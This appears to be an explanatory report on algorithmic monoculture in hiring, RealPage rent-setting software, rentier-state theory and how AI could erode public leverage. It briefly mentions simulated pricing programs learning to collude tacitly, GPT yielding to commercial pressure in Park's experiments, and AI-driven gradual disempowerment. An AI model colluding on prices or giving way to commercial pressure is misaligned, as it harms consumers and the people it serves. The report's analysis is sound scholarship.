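|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00001% |
| 5 | 0.003% |
| 8 | 0.4% |
| 9 | 2% |
| 10 | 10% |

A single employer that still decides for itself reduces the risk from 10% to 2%. But that employer has no reason to take this benefit into account, and it could halve its own error rate by switching.

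The shared system also makes it possible to influence the whole sector at once. Someone who wanted to keep union organisers out of an industry would once have had to persuade ten employers, and some might have refused or told a journalist. With a shared system, one change to the software would be enough, and the employers might never notice. A regulator could also use the shared system to remove a bias from all ten at once.

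*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) points out a weakness in the example. If 100 candidates apply for 90 jobs, ten will be left without one whether or not the employers share a ranking. Under a shared ranking, someone who narrowly misses one job is near the top of the list for the next. So a shared system changes who is excluded but not how many, unless employers leave jobs empty.

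This is a good objection to the claim that shared hiring software causes unemployment. It applies less well to lending, because the number of loans isn't fixed and every lender can turn down anyone below a certain score. It also doesn't remove the concern about power, because a supplier whose ranking determines which ten people go without work has a lot of influence over them, even if ten others would otherwise have gone without work instead.

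Hedden and Raghavan argue that whether the excluded people tend to come from one social group depends on the algorithms. If every available algorithm ranks one group or another at the bottom, employers who all use the same one are certain to exclude a whole group, whereas with a mixture, someone from each group might get a job. If no algorithm is that biased, a shared one can't exclude a whole group, but a mixture still could by chance.

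### How a better system can lead to worse hiring

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that a more accurate system can lower the average quality of decisions when many firms use it, even if nothing unusual happens and every firm chooses sensibly.

In their model, two firms, in random order, each hire one person from the same group of candidates. Each firm can use its own recruiter's ranking or an algorithm's. The algorithm is more accurate than either recruiter, but it gives both firms the same ranking, whereas the recruiters make independent mistakes.

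Suppose there are three candidates, worth 10, 5 and 0 to either firm. A recruiter puts the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. With these invented values, the average value of the person a firm hires is:

| | Rival uses its recruiter | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| **This firm uses its recruiter** | 6.21 | 6.14 |
| **This firm uses the algorithm** | 6.38 | 6.18 |

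(The calculation uses the Mallows model, in which each pair of candidates in the wrong order makes a ranking less likely by a fixed factor. The factor here is 2 for recruiters and about 2.17 for the algorithm.)

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both adopt it and get 6.18, when they could have had 6.21. They do worse because the firm that hires second has to take the algorithm's second choice. If the algorithm has underrated an excellent candidate, both firms miss her, whereas a second recruiter would assess the candidates afresh and might notice her.

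Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this can happen whenever two conditions hold:

1. When two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the first choice in each is still better on average than the second choice in the same ranking. A fresh opinion is then worth more than the next name on an old list.
2. The firm that hires second does better when the first firm used a less accurate ranking, because a good candidate is more likely to be left.

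Under these conditions, however accurate the recruiters are, there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms would adopt even though it leaves them jointly worse off. The Mallows model of ranking errors always meets both conditions, but other models don't. In the Plackett–Luce model, a standard alternative, a fresh ranking is no better than the next name on the existing list, so sharing an algorithm does no harm.

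The losses also seem to be small. In the example above, the firms lose about 0.5%, and only if the algorithm puts the best candidate first between about 59.3% and 60.5% of the time. If it were more accurate, both firms would gain by sharing it, and if it were less accurate, one of them would keep its recruiter. In one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's own examples, the loss is about 4%.

Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) prove in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* that firms choosing for themselves get at least half of the best total value they could have had, for any number of firms and shared systems. This is a limit on the worst case, so typical losses should be much smaller. But the proof assumes that every ranking is more likely to put two candidates in the right order than the wrong one. If a system has a strong bias against some candidates, that assumption fails and the losses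 have no fixed limit.

Both papers measure only what employers gain from the people they hire, so they leave out the effects on rejected candidates and the supplier's influence. If hiring quality is all that matters, the case against employers sharing a good algorithm is fairly weak.

### Do different models make different mistakes?

Employers could avoid monoculture by buying from different suppliers, but this helps only if the suppliers' models make different mistakes. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, 2022) was an early test of whether decision-makers that share components, such as training data, end up rejecting the same people. Sharing training data reliably had this effect. The results were mixed for systems built on the same foundation model (a large general model that developers adapt to particular tasks), because they depended considerably on how the model was adapted.

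More recently, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, whereas they would have matched a third of the time if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In a second set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance.

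Models from the same company had more errors in common. But so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and used different designs. If that continues, buying from several of the best suppliers will give less protection as the models improve.

Random guessing is a weak baseline, though, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and two well-informed people would also tend to choose the same ones. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike.

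They also simulated hiring, using 20 models to rate 60 real résumés. Each employer interviewed the top quarter. If 20 employers had ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would have got no interviews. When each employer used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. Some of these people were no doubt poor matches for the job, so not all of these rejections were mistakes.

Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, looked for the source of the agreement. They tested ten models from ten companies, each before and after its developer's further training. Each model chose which of two invented applicants to interview for vacancies in 76 occupations. The researchers varied one applicant's name and graduation date to suggest a different race, sex or age, and asked each model 20 times per variation. They counted an applicant as systemically excluded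 if at least nine of the ten models chose that applicant less than half the time.

The further training raised the share of excluded applicants from 5.6% to 17.3%. Most of the increase arose because the trained models gave more weight to skills and experience and so more often chose the same candidate, which is what an employer would want. That part of the increase was unrelated to race, sex or age. One applicant in each pair has to be rejected, and if the other is clearly better, rejecting the weaker one all ten times is not a mistake.

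Eight of the ten models became less favourable to older applicants after the further training, and the trained models excluded 20.1% of applicants over 40 compared with 14.5% of those under 40. Bone and colleagues cite earlier research which found that discrimination varied a great deal between employers before large language models, so a person who faced it at one firm could try another. Their own study used fairly small models and short profiles instead of full résumés, so the percentages may not carry over to real hiring.

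Forecasts show a similar pattern, but the best-known number probably overstates it. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave three older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, and Spiro describes the models as "a single oracle with noise". Some of that correlation comes from the method, which defines error as the forecast minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), so the same outcomes help determine every model's errors. Two people who had never met and answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors by this measure.

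Spiro also checked whether human forecasters on Metaculus had moved towards the models' answers after the release of ChatGPT. They had, but no more than one would expect from people learning what was going to happen. The test was inconclusive because it had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. The forecasters were also much more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to defer to the models.

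Together, these studies make it likely that a sector using five suppliers' models gets fewer than five independent judgements. They don't show that the suppliers are interchangeable. In Park's experiments, GPT gave way to commercial pressure much more often than Claude did. If two suppliers' models make the same mistakes, both sets of customers are exposed to them, but the models still have separate owners, and neither owner can change the decisions of the other's customers.

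### RealPage and American rents

Rent-setting software is the most complete real example of competitors following the same system. RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to owners and managers of apartment buildings. In August 2024, the US Department of Justice and eight states sued RealPage under competition law.

According to their complaint, landlords gave RealPage private data, including the rents on signed leases and how many apartments were occupied or about to become vacant. In return, each landlord received a recommended rent for each type of apartment. The software updated these rents daily using data from that landlord and its competitors. Landlords could let the software accept recommendations automatically. The government alleged that RealPage's advisers also pressed property managers to follow the recommendations.

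Landlords had an obvious reason to join. The journalism organisation ProPublica reported in 2022 that RealPage promised on its website to help landlords "outperform the market" by 3% to 7%. A landlord lost little by handing over data if its rivals were doing the same, and one that stayed out would know less than they did. Unlike the firms in the layoff model, which were caught in a trap, landlords could all gain from joining, at their tenants' expense.

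The government's main claims were that landlords had unlawfully agreed to share sensitive information and align their prices through RealPage, and that RealPage had monopolised the market for this kind of software, of which it held about 80%. The complaint quoted a landlord who liked the product because it used other subscribers' private data to suggest rents, and who called this "classic price fixing".

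RealPage denied breaking the law. It argued that its customers set their own rents and that the software often recommends lowering them. Accounts also differed on how much the software determined rents in practice. RealPage said landlords accepted fewer than half of its recommendations for new leases, while former employees told ProPublica that the share was as high as 90%.

In November 2025, the Justice Department and RealPage proposed a settlement. RealPage agreed that its software would stop using competitors' private data to set current rents, and would use such data to train its models only when it was at least a year old. It also agreed to change features that made rents easier to raise than to lower, and to accept a court-appointed monitor. It paid no fine and did not admit wrongdoing. In a separate case brought by tenants, 26 companies agreed to pay more than $141 million, including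 $50 million from Greystar, the largest apartment manager in the country. No trial in the government's case established how the software had affected rents.

Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim studied the effect of pricing software on rents in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, using building-level data from 2005 to 2019. Buildings with the software raised rents more than others when demand was strong and cut them more when it was weak, as one would expect if the software responded better to the market. But the overall pattern better fitted a model in which landlords coordinated than one in which each maximised its own profit. Calder-Wang and Kim estimated that coordination raised rents by about $25 a month per apartment.

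The White House Council of Economic Advisers (2024), in *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing*, estimated the cost at $70 a month, or $3.8 billion in total for 2023. The gap between $25 and $70 is a reason not to rely too heavily on either estimate. Both depend on a model of what rents would have been under normal competition, which nobody can observe.

### Three reasons why prices might rise

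Pricing software could raise prices in at least three ways, and RealPage's critics don't always distinguish them.

The software might simply forecast demand better. A landlord who learns that his apartments are underpriced will raise the rent, and he would gain from this even if none of his competitors had the software. Tenants may dislike the increase, but it requires no coordination between landlords.

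Competitors might also learn from each other's private data. A landlord who knows that the building across the street is nearly full has less reason to offer a discount. This requires a supplier that collects data from both landlords.

The third possibility is tacit coordination, in which firms keep prices high without ever agreeing to, because each expects the others to match any cut. Fast software makes this easier, because a firm that cuts its price gains almost no customers if its rivals match the cut within minutes. In simulations by Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), simple pricing programs learned to keep prices high by trial and error, without communicating or being instructed to collude. They punished a price cut with a temporary price war, then gradually returned to high prices.

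German petrol stations provide the best evidence for the third explanation. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark and colleagues studied what happened after pricing software became widely available there in 2017. They had no list of the stations that used it, so they identified likely users by sudden changes in behaviour, such as a station starting to change its prices much more often. They also used decisions by the brands' headquarters to account for any other differences between stations that chose the software and those that didn't.

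Stations with no local competitor didn't raise their margins after adopting the software. In places with two stations, margins stayed about the same if only one adopted it. If both did, margins rose by about 28%, according to the 2020 version of the study. The increase didn't begin until about a year after both had adopted it.

Better forecasting doesn't easily explain this, because it should also have helped stations without competitors. Shared private data is also an unlikely explanation, because German stations have to report their prices to a public database. The delay is consistent with the software, or the people running it, gradually learning that price cuts aren't profitable. The study's main weakness is that the researchers had to infer which stations had adopted the software. They also couldn't tell whether neighbouring stations used the same supplier, so the study doesn't show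 that a common supplier is necessary for this effect.

This result is worrying because drivers might pay more even though competition between suppliers would prevent any one of them from controlling petrol prices.

The RealPage settlement could help show which explanation for rents is right. If rents fall compared with those in similar buildings once the software stops using competitors' current data, the shared data probably mattered. If they don't, either the software was mostly forecasting demand or landlords can coordinate without the data.

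### Shared models in finance

Financial supervisors worry more about everyone making the same mistake at once than about high prices. The Financial Stability Board, which brings together central banks and regulators from the largest economies, warned in *The Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that widespread use of the same models and data could make trading, lending and pricing more correlated. This could deepen a market fall, since investors using similar models may all try to sell together and find no buyers. The board listed dependence on a few suppliers as a separate weakness, because an interruption at one could disrupt many institutions simultaneously.

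The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) extended the concern to lending. If many banks rely on a model that underestimates some risk, they could all make too many bad loans, and no single bank would look unusual until the losses arrived. This could happen with Upstart's model, which many American lenders share. A regulator that examined each lender separately might find its share of such loans acceptable and miss that the loans would all go wrong in the same recession.

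In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, the three outside suppliers of AI models that firms named most often accounted for 44% of all mentions, up from 18% two years earlier. This suggests growing concentration, but it does not show how much firms rely on each supplier. Using the same supplier also does not always lead to the same trades, because a bank and a pension fund can have different goals and ask the same model different questions.

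These warnings mostly concern what could happen. Investors have followed each other into bubbles and panics for centuries without AI, so it would be hard to tell how much a shared model had contributed to a new one. Supervisors could respond by using their powers over critical suppliers, but they would first need to know which institutions use which models, and for what.

### The case for common systems

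Raghavan helped start the debate in 2021 with the two-firm model. Five years later, he and Hedden concluded that most objections to monoculture fail and that the rest aren't decisive.

Part of their argument is that human recruiters don't make independent mistakes either. Recruiters tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with foreign accents, so an applicant may meet the same prejudice at every firm. A shared system at least treats the same application the same way. It can also be easier to check for bias, because the outcomes follow from one ranking, whereas with ninety different systems they depend on every system and on which employer hires first.

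Some applicants gain too. In Kim and colleagues' simulated job market, people who found work were more likely to get an employer they wanted when all employers used one model, because good candidates received several offers and could choose. Sending many applications also mattered less, which helps people who don't have time to apply everywhere. Applying for 30 jobs instead of one made a person about seven times as likely to find work when employers chose at random, but only about twice as likely when employers shared a model.

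Employers benefited from accurate models as well as varied ones. They hired the best-rated applicants most reliably when each used a recent model from a different company, even though those models shared more errors than randomly chosen ones. They did worst when they all used the same randomly chosen model.

Hedden and Raghavan found that a shared system can outperform separate ones if it averages their assessments, an approach known as an ensemble. In their simulations with 1,000 candidates, the ensemble chose slightly better people than separate systems did, and an ordinary shared system did worse than both. They doubt anyone would build such an ensemble in practice, because collecting all the information that different employers use would be expensive.

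They take more seriously the objection that a shared system may stop learning about options that did badly at first. Suppose that, by chance, the first few recruiters who see a good candidate's profile aren't interested. A system that always shows the most promising people will stop showing her, and so never correct its mistake. If several systems learned separately, the others might still show her. In simulations where 1,000 people in turn chose whichever of two options had done better so far, separate groups identified the better option more often than one group that shared everything.

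The arguments for common systems are strongest where an outsider can inspect the system and make its owner correct it. RealPage's software was also a common system, but tenants couldn't see how it worked, and to avoid it they would have had to know which landlords ignored it. An ensemble could be more accurate than any of the models in it, but it wouldn't solve this problem, because one supplier would still decide which models to include and how much weight to give each.

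## Rentier states: the theory and the evidence

Emerson's idea that one side's power comes from the other's dependence on it also applies to governments and their citizens. Most governments need their citizens' taxes, which gives citizens some power over them. A government that sells enough oil can do without those taxes. Since the 1970s, political scientists have argued that such a government has less reason to listen to its citizens. Researchers still disagree about how often this happens, and the strongest evidence comes from one region.

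### What makes a state a rentier

A rent is income from controlling a scarce asset, beyond what it takes to keep that asset in use. If a barrel of oil costs $20 to produce, including a normal return on the investment, and sells for $70, the rent is $50. A rentier state gets most of its revenue from rents and little from taxing its people's work.

The Iranian economist Hossein Mahdavy gave the term "rentier state" its modern meaning in a 1970 essay on Iran, applying it to states that receive large rents from foreign individuals, companies or governments. Mahdavy wrote mostly about economic development, but he noted that such a government could expand without taxing its citizens, and could use the money to bribe pressure groups and coerce dissidents. Hazem Beblawi narrowed the definition in *The Rentier State* (1987), which he edited with Giacomo Luciani, by requiring that foreigners pay the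 rent, that the state receive it directly, and that only a few people help to produce it. Smith and Waldner report in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, a history and reassessment of this research, that writers of the period summed up the idea as "no representation without taxation".

Beblawi's definition covers more than oil. It usually includes copper, because mines employ few people and the state can take much of the profit. It usually excludes coffee, because many people grow it and they receive most of the money. So if the theory is right, exports of oil and minerals should weaken democracy, but exports of crops shouldn't.

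### How oil income could weaken accountability

Low taxes may weaken people's demands for representation. Suppose a government spends $10 billion a year and raises all of it in taxes. If people refuse to pay half of what they owe, it loses $5 billion and will probably have to negotiate. If oil provides $9 billion of the budget, the same refusal costs it only $500 million.

Historians have used a similar argument to explain how parliaments gained power in England and France, where monarchs needed to raise taxes. There are some parallels in the Middle East. Jill Crystal found that the rulers of Kuwait and Qatar became less accountable to merchants after the discovery of oil, and Laurie Brand found that Jordanians pressed harder for representation when foreign aid and money sent home by workers abroad fell in the 1980s. But John Waterbury objected that heavy taxes in the region had led to revolts,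 especially in the countryside, rather than demands for democracy.

Governments can also use oil money to buy support. *How Institutions Affect Development in Resource-Based Economies* (Chirkova, 2017) cites World Bank estimates that up to 80% of the Gulf states' citizens worked in the public sector in the 1990s. People whose salaries come from the government have a good reason not to oppose it. Other governments provide cheap fuel and electricity, or generous pensions.

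Governments can use oil revenue to repress people who still want democracy. During an oil boom in the 1990s, the Republic of Congo built up its armed forces and trained a special presidential guard.

A slower effect is that independent groups, such as business associations, unions and charities, struggle to grow when the state is the main source of money and jobs. These groups can organise opposition, and scholars disagree about whether governments weaken them on purpose. Kiren Aziz Chaudhry argued that Middle Eastern governments in the 1970s deliberately destroyed independent institutions. Ruth First found no consistent policy against an independent business class in Libya, but thought that the state's own companies and its links with foreign capital left little room for one. If First is right, a government can weaken potential opponents by running businesses, even if it doesn't intend to.

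### Ross's test

Most of the early research consisted of case studies from the Middle East, where almost every oil state had always been authoritarian. It was therefore hard to separate the effect of oil from that of religion, culture or colonial history. Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, tested the theory on 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He scored each country's democracy from 0 to 10 and estimated how it depended on conditions five years earlier. Leaving out some of the other factors he controlled for, his main equation is

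democracy = 0.253 × earlier democracy − 0.0346 × oil + 0.922 × ln(income) + other factors

where *oil* is fuel exports as a percentage of GDP and *income* is GDP per person. Oil therefore has two effects, because it also makes the country richer, which tends to make it more democratic.

For example, a country of 20 million people with an average income of $1,720 and no oil has a GDP of $34.4 billion. If it finds a field that produces $10 billion of oil a year for export, GDP rises to $44.4 billion, and oil makes up 22.5% of it. The oil lowers the country's democracy score by 0.0346 × 22.5, or 0.78, while the extra income raises it by 0.922 × ln(44.4/34.4), or 0.24, for a net fall of 0.54 points. Ross calculated that the same field would lower the score by about 0.93 points in a country with an average income of $800, but by only 0.16 in one with an income of $8,000.

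Minerals had a similar effect to oil, but food and other crops didn't, as we would expect from Beblawi's definition. For a state as reliant on oil as Kuwait or Nigeria in 1995, the estimated loss was about 1.5 points.

Ross then looked for how oil might have this effect. If oil weakens democracy by keeping taxes low, its estimated effect should shrink once the equation also includes taxes. It did, but only by 17%. Including government consumption reduced it by 7%, and military spending by 6%. So these measures left most of the effect unexplained, perhaps because they are crude. Total government consumption, for instance, doesn't show how much the government spent on buying support.

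Ross's results also gave two reasons for caution. When he controlled for anything else that set the seven states of the Arabian Peninsula apart, the estimated effect of oil fell by about 60%, though it remained statistically significant. He also reported in a footnote that oil had no significant effect in a fixed-effects model. This kind of model compares each country with itself at other times, which removes the influence of anything that never changes, such as its colonial past.

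### Following countries over time

That footnote anticipated the most influential challenge to the theory, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo's *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They argued that countries with oil differ from countries without it in many ways that researchers can't measure, and that the best way to deal with this is to follow each country over time. They used data going as far back as 1800.

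They first plotted resource income against democracy in 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals. As resource income rose, democracy tended to fall in eight of the countries and rise in 19, with no clear pattern in the other 26. They also estimated a fixed-effects model for 163 countries, in which more oil income was associated with slightly more democracy.

Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and objected that most of it came from a period when the theory couldn't have applied. No country produced even $100 worth of oil per person before 1918. For decades after that, a few Western companies, sometimes called the Seven Sisters, kept most of the rent from oil in developing countries. Governments took it over in the 1970s, mainly by nationalising the industry. By one estimate the paper cites, nationalisation raised the governments' share of oil profits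 from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974.

The timing of the change in democracy roughly fits this account. Between 1940 and 1980, dictatorships with and without significant oil production became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, those without significant oil production became democratic more than twice as often as those with it. If only countries producing at least $500 worth of oil per person count as producers, non-producers became democratic five times as often as producers.

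Andersen and Ross also objected that the study of the 53 countries had no control group. Suppose that the average oil state rises from 20 to 30 on a hundred-point scale of democracy, while the average state without oil rises from 30 to 60. Anyone who followed only the oil states would conclude that oil had done no harm, even though those states gained 20 points less than the others. This objection doesn't apply to Haber and Menaldo's model of 163 countries, which included states without oil. But when Andersen and Ross allowed the effect of oil in that model to change around 1980, they found that it was negative in the later period.

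This is a good answer to the claim that the effect disappears when researchers follow countries over time, but it doesn't settle how large the effect is. In a fixed-effects model with a five-year lag, an extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowered democracy by one point out of 100 if the change came in 1980, and by 4.7 points if it came in 1984. An estimate that varies this much with the choice of year is hard to rely on. Andersen and Ross also acknowledge that they can't prove nationalisation was the cause, because the data on when each government took control of its oil are poor. Much else changed in the same years, and a wave of democratisation began in countries that mostly had no oil.

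### Which claims survive

Part of the dispute comes from mixing up two claims. Oil might make a country less democratic than it was, or it might help an existing dictatorship last longer. Smith and Waldner point out that the early studies of the Middle East made only the second claim, whereas Ross's equation did not separate the two. Ross later narrowed his position, writing in *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (2013) that petroleum makes authoritarian regimes more durable, increases some kinds of corruption and, under certain conditions, is associated with violent conflict in poorer countries.

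Even the claim that oil makes dictatorships more durable doesn't hold everywhere. Since the early 1980s, oil producers in Latin America have become democratic, while those in the Middle East have stayed autocratic. Most African producers made some progress towards democracy, then stalled or slipped back. In Southeast Asia, some democratised and others remained firm dictatorships. Thad Dunning found that Latin American dictatorships with oil were more likely to become democracies than those without it, according to *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?*. Terry Lynn Karl argued that oil money had helped Venezuela sustain its democracy.

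Smith and Waldner conclude that if oil does harm democracy, it does so overwhelmingly in the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. Even there, they suspect that much of the pattern comes from survivorship bias, which arises when data include only the cases that lasted long enough to be counted. If oil helped small monarchies survive as separate states, while similar ones without oil were absorbed by larger neighbours, the data would contain many oil-rich monarchies and few oil-poor ones. Oil would then appear to preserve monarchy even if it had only helped the countries stay independent. After correcting for this bias, they found no evidence of an effect on democracy. They also think that oil may have helped some new democracies elsewhere to last.

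Some evidence from outside the Gulf points the other way. Ellis Goldberg, Erik Wibbels and Eric Mvukiyehe studied American states using data going back to the 1920s. States with more income from oil and coal had lower taxes and less competitive elections for governor, even though private companies owned the industry. So rents may make politics less competitive even where they don't end democracy, and researchers who count only changes of regime would miss this effect.

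On balance, the claim that oil turns democracies into dictatorships has little support. The claim that oil has helped some existing dictatorships survive since about 1980 is more credible, but the evidence for it depends heavily on a few states that had much in common besides oil.

### Having resources and depending on them

The results also depend heavily on how researchers measure oil wealth. They can measure abundance, which is how much of a resource a country has or produces per person, or dependence, which is how large that resource is compared with the rest of the economy.

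Suppose two countries each produce $1,000 worth of oil per person. One earns another $1,000 per person from everything else, and the other earns $49,000. They have the same oil abundance, but their oil dependence, meaning oil's share of the economy, is 50% in the first and 2% in the second. If a civil war halves the first country's other income, its dependence rises to 67% even though it produces no more oil. A researcher could then find that dependence is correlated with bad government even if oil caused none of it.

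Ross's 2001 study used fuel exports as a share of GDP, which measures dependence on fuel exports. According to NYU DRI's *An oil purse is a curse, of course?* (2010), the economists Christa Brunnschweiler and Erwin Bulte found that resource abundance goes with faster growth and better institutions, and argued that conflict and poor institutions cause dependence. Andersen and Ross avoided this problem by using oil production per person.

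Mahdavy's argument was about the government's budget, so the share of public revenue that comes from rents fits it more closely than either of these quantities. Haber and Menaldo could collect this share for only 18 countries. It also leaves out the size of the budget, and a government that gets 80% of a tiny budget from oil has little to spend on buying support.

### Growth is a separate question

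The term "resource curse" originally referred to economic growth. The geographer Richard Auty introduced it in 1993 to describe resource-rich developing countries that had failed to grow, and Jeffrey Sachs and Andrew Warner popularised the idea with a statistical study in 1995. Two common explanations for the curse don't depend on whether citizens pay taxes. One is "Dutch disease", in which oil exports push up the value of a country's currency and make its other exports too expensive to compete. The other is that commodity prices swing widely, which makes it hard for governments and businesses to plan.

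A country can therefore have authoritarian rule or a stagnant economy without having both. Venezuela became a democracy in 1958 and remained one for decades, but Chirkova reports that its income per person had not grown overall since 1961.

The evidence on growth is mixed as well. Van der Ploeg's survey *Natural Resources* (2011) concluded that resources can be a curse or a blessing, and that the harm is greater where prices are volatile and institutions are weak. According to *Dutch Disease and the Resource Curse* (2026), researchers have since turned to household spending and child mortality, and some have found that extraction can improve people's lives. People can become healthier and richer under a government they can't remove, so these results don't count against the political theory.

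### Why earlier institutions matter

Norway had been a democracy for decades when it found oil, and it still is one. Wiens (2013), in *Natural Resources and Institutional Development*, uses a formal model to explain why it might matter whether democracy or oil comes first.

In the model, rulers bargain with the people whose support they need. How much these people can demand depends on how much the ruler needs them and whether they could withdraw their support without making themselves worse off. A ruler who needs money from many people may have to accept limits on his power, such as a legislature that controls the budget, because they wouldn't otherwise trust him with their money.

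Oil money removes this reason to accept limits. A ruler who faces no limits before he comes to rely on oil has little incentive to create them afterwards. But if a country already has strong institutions, the ruler still needs broad support to stay in office, even when he needs less tax, so he has to spend the oil money in ways that benefit many people. If he depends on only a small group, it is cheaper to reward its members privately, with monopolies or government jobs.

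This makes reform difficult. Outsiders often advise oil states to let citizens oversee government spending, but the rulers who would have to introduce this oversight benefit from its absence. Wiens therefore recommends making rulers less reliant on resource income.

Early institutions can't be the whole explanation, though. Mexico and Indonesia became democracies at the end of the twentieth century, after decades as major oil producers, and Venezuela became one in 1958, long after it found oil. The effect of early institutions is also hard to separate from that of wealth, because countries that had strong institutions before they found oil were usually richer too.

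*Institutions and the resource curse* (Hodler, Lechner and Raschky, 2023), a study of 3,800 African districts, partly supports the argument. It found that mining did more for economic development, and led to less conflict, where institutions were stronger. But when world mineral prices rose, the quality of institutions made little difference to the effects. The study measured development and conflict, so its results bear only indirectly on democracy.

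### Two stable outcomes

If weak institutions make a country dependent on resource extraction, and that dependence weakens its institutions further, the country could stay dependent. *Institutional dynamics produce resource curse traps* (Molla, Levin and Weber, 2026) presents a mathematical model of this feedback, based partly on visits to Appalachia, a mining region of the United States. In the model, public institutions turn income from resources into schools, infrastructure and other services, which help other industries grow. Extraction weakens the institutions, so less of the income reaches these services. The region then has fewer other industries and depends more on extraction.

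The model has two stable outcomes. In one, a region has a varied economy and strong institutions, and in the other it has neither. Regions that start with better education and stronger social ties are more likely to reach the first.

An example with invented numbers shows why a region might not recover from a temporary shock. Suppose a region's institutions have a score from 0 to 10. Above 4 they improve until they reach 8, and below 4 they decline until they reach 2. A region at 8 has a bad year and falls to 3. When conditions return to normal, its institutions keep declining because they are still below 4. Once they reach 2, the region needs an improvement of more than 2 points to recover, and a smaller improvement will fade.

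Molla and colleagues found that a fall in commodity prices could set off such a collapse, and that a recovery in prices might not reverse it. But Weber told Clase (2026, *The “Resource Curse”*) that enough investment in education, communities and infrastructure could push a region back towards a varied economy.

*Why do elites extend property rights* (2024) presents a different model that also has a threshold a society must pass to escape a poor and unequal state. The threshold is higher when raw materials are more valuable and when the initial elite is smaller.

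These models show that a trap is possible if their assumptions hold, but not how many countries are in one or how large a push a country would need to escape.

### When rents should weaken accountability

If the theory is right, its mechanism should be strongest under these conditions:

1. **The government receives the rent.** Oil that mainly enriches foreign companies gives a ruler little to spend.
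2. **The rent is large compared with what the government would otherwise have to raise from its people.** A rich country can produce a lot of oil and still pay for most public services through taxes.
3. **Few people are needed to produce it.** Where production takes many workers, they can still put pressure on the government by stopping work.
4. **Rulers can spend it without anyone's permission.** Courts, legislatures and competitive elections can prevent this if they are strong before the money arrives, and so can rules like those of the public funds that hold oil income in Norway and Alaska.
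5. **Rulers use it to keep enough allies.** The shah of Iran spent much of his country's oil income on the military, but Theda Skocpol argued that he had no alliance with any independent social class. A revolution overthrew him in 1979, when he had both the money and the army.

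## What happens to public leverage when income comes from AI

A government that sells oil needs less tax from its people, but the oil doesn't make their work less valuable to employers. AI could both reduce the government's need for tax and make people's work less valuable. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) argues that states and companies would then have little reason to invest in ordinary people. This could happen without anyone intending it. The argument concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work.

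### Why states and companies invest in people

Powerful organisations have practical reasons to look after people. A government that builds good schools gets more productive workers, who pay more tax. A company that pays well attracts skilled staff, who bring in more profit. People can also threaten those in power by voting against them or rebelling. If the money comes from AI instead, spending on schools and salaries no longer brings in more tax or profit, and these threats are the only practical reason left to look after people.

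Drago and Laine expect companies to replace their staff from the bottom up. In their example, set in 2030, an AI system does the work of a junior employee for $10,000 a year, at least 80% less than the employee costs. At first, most firms hire fewer juniors but dismiss nobody. As the systems improve, a recession or a bad quarter gives managers a reason for layoffs, and each new generation of AI replaces more senior staff. Firms that hold back lose business to their rivals. At many firms only the top executives are left, and at a few the board replaces them too, though Drago and Laine call this last stage their most speculative.

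They accept that regulation, unions, sceptical managers or weak competition could slow all this down, and they reject the view that it is inevitable.

The weakest step in the argument is that rulers who don't need citizens for revenue will neglect them. A ruler who gains nothing from healthy, educated citizens may still pay for their health and education. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person between 1995 and 2014, a little over $8,000 a year, and each had the same ruler for decades. From 1971 to 2010, deaths among young children fell from 159 to 9 per 1,000 births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog argue that such differences arise because rulers who face a real danger of revolt spend on welfare to prevent it.

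So a lot depends on whether people could still threaten a government that didn't need their work.

### Control through votes and control through work

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI could weaken those threats too. It distinguishes two ways people keep institutions responsive. Explicit control is what people do on purpose, such as voting, going on strike, or choosing what to buy. Implicit control comes from institutions needing people to function, and it is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it. An army, for example, needs soldiers who will follow orders, and a tax office needs staff, as well as taxpayers who mostly pay without being forced. Even a harsh government has to keep these people alive and reasonably cooperative.

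Kulveit and colleagues apply this to three systems:

- **The economy.** People do most of the work and buy most of the products. If AI does the work, people lose their wages, and with them most of their influence over what companies produce.
- **Culture.** Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so a belief that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. If AI systems write and pass on much of what people read and watch, a harmful idea could survive without that check.
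- **The state.** Governments need people for taxes, for the army and police, and for making and applying laws. Soldiers can refuse an order, and officials can use their discretion. Software might do neither.

Governments usually restrain companies through regulation, and public opinion usually restrains governments. But these connections can also spread harm. The tobacco industry spent decades using its money to influence both laws and attitudes to smoking. A company that earns a fortune by replacing workers with AI could likewise lobby against limits on doing so, then use the extra income to lobby harder.

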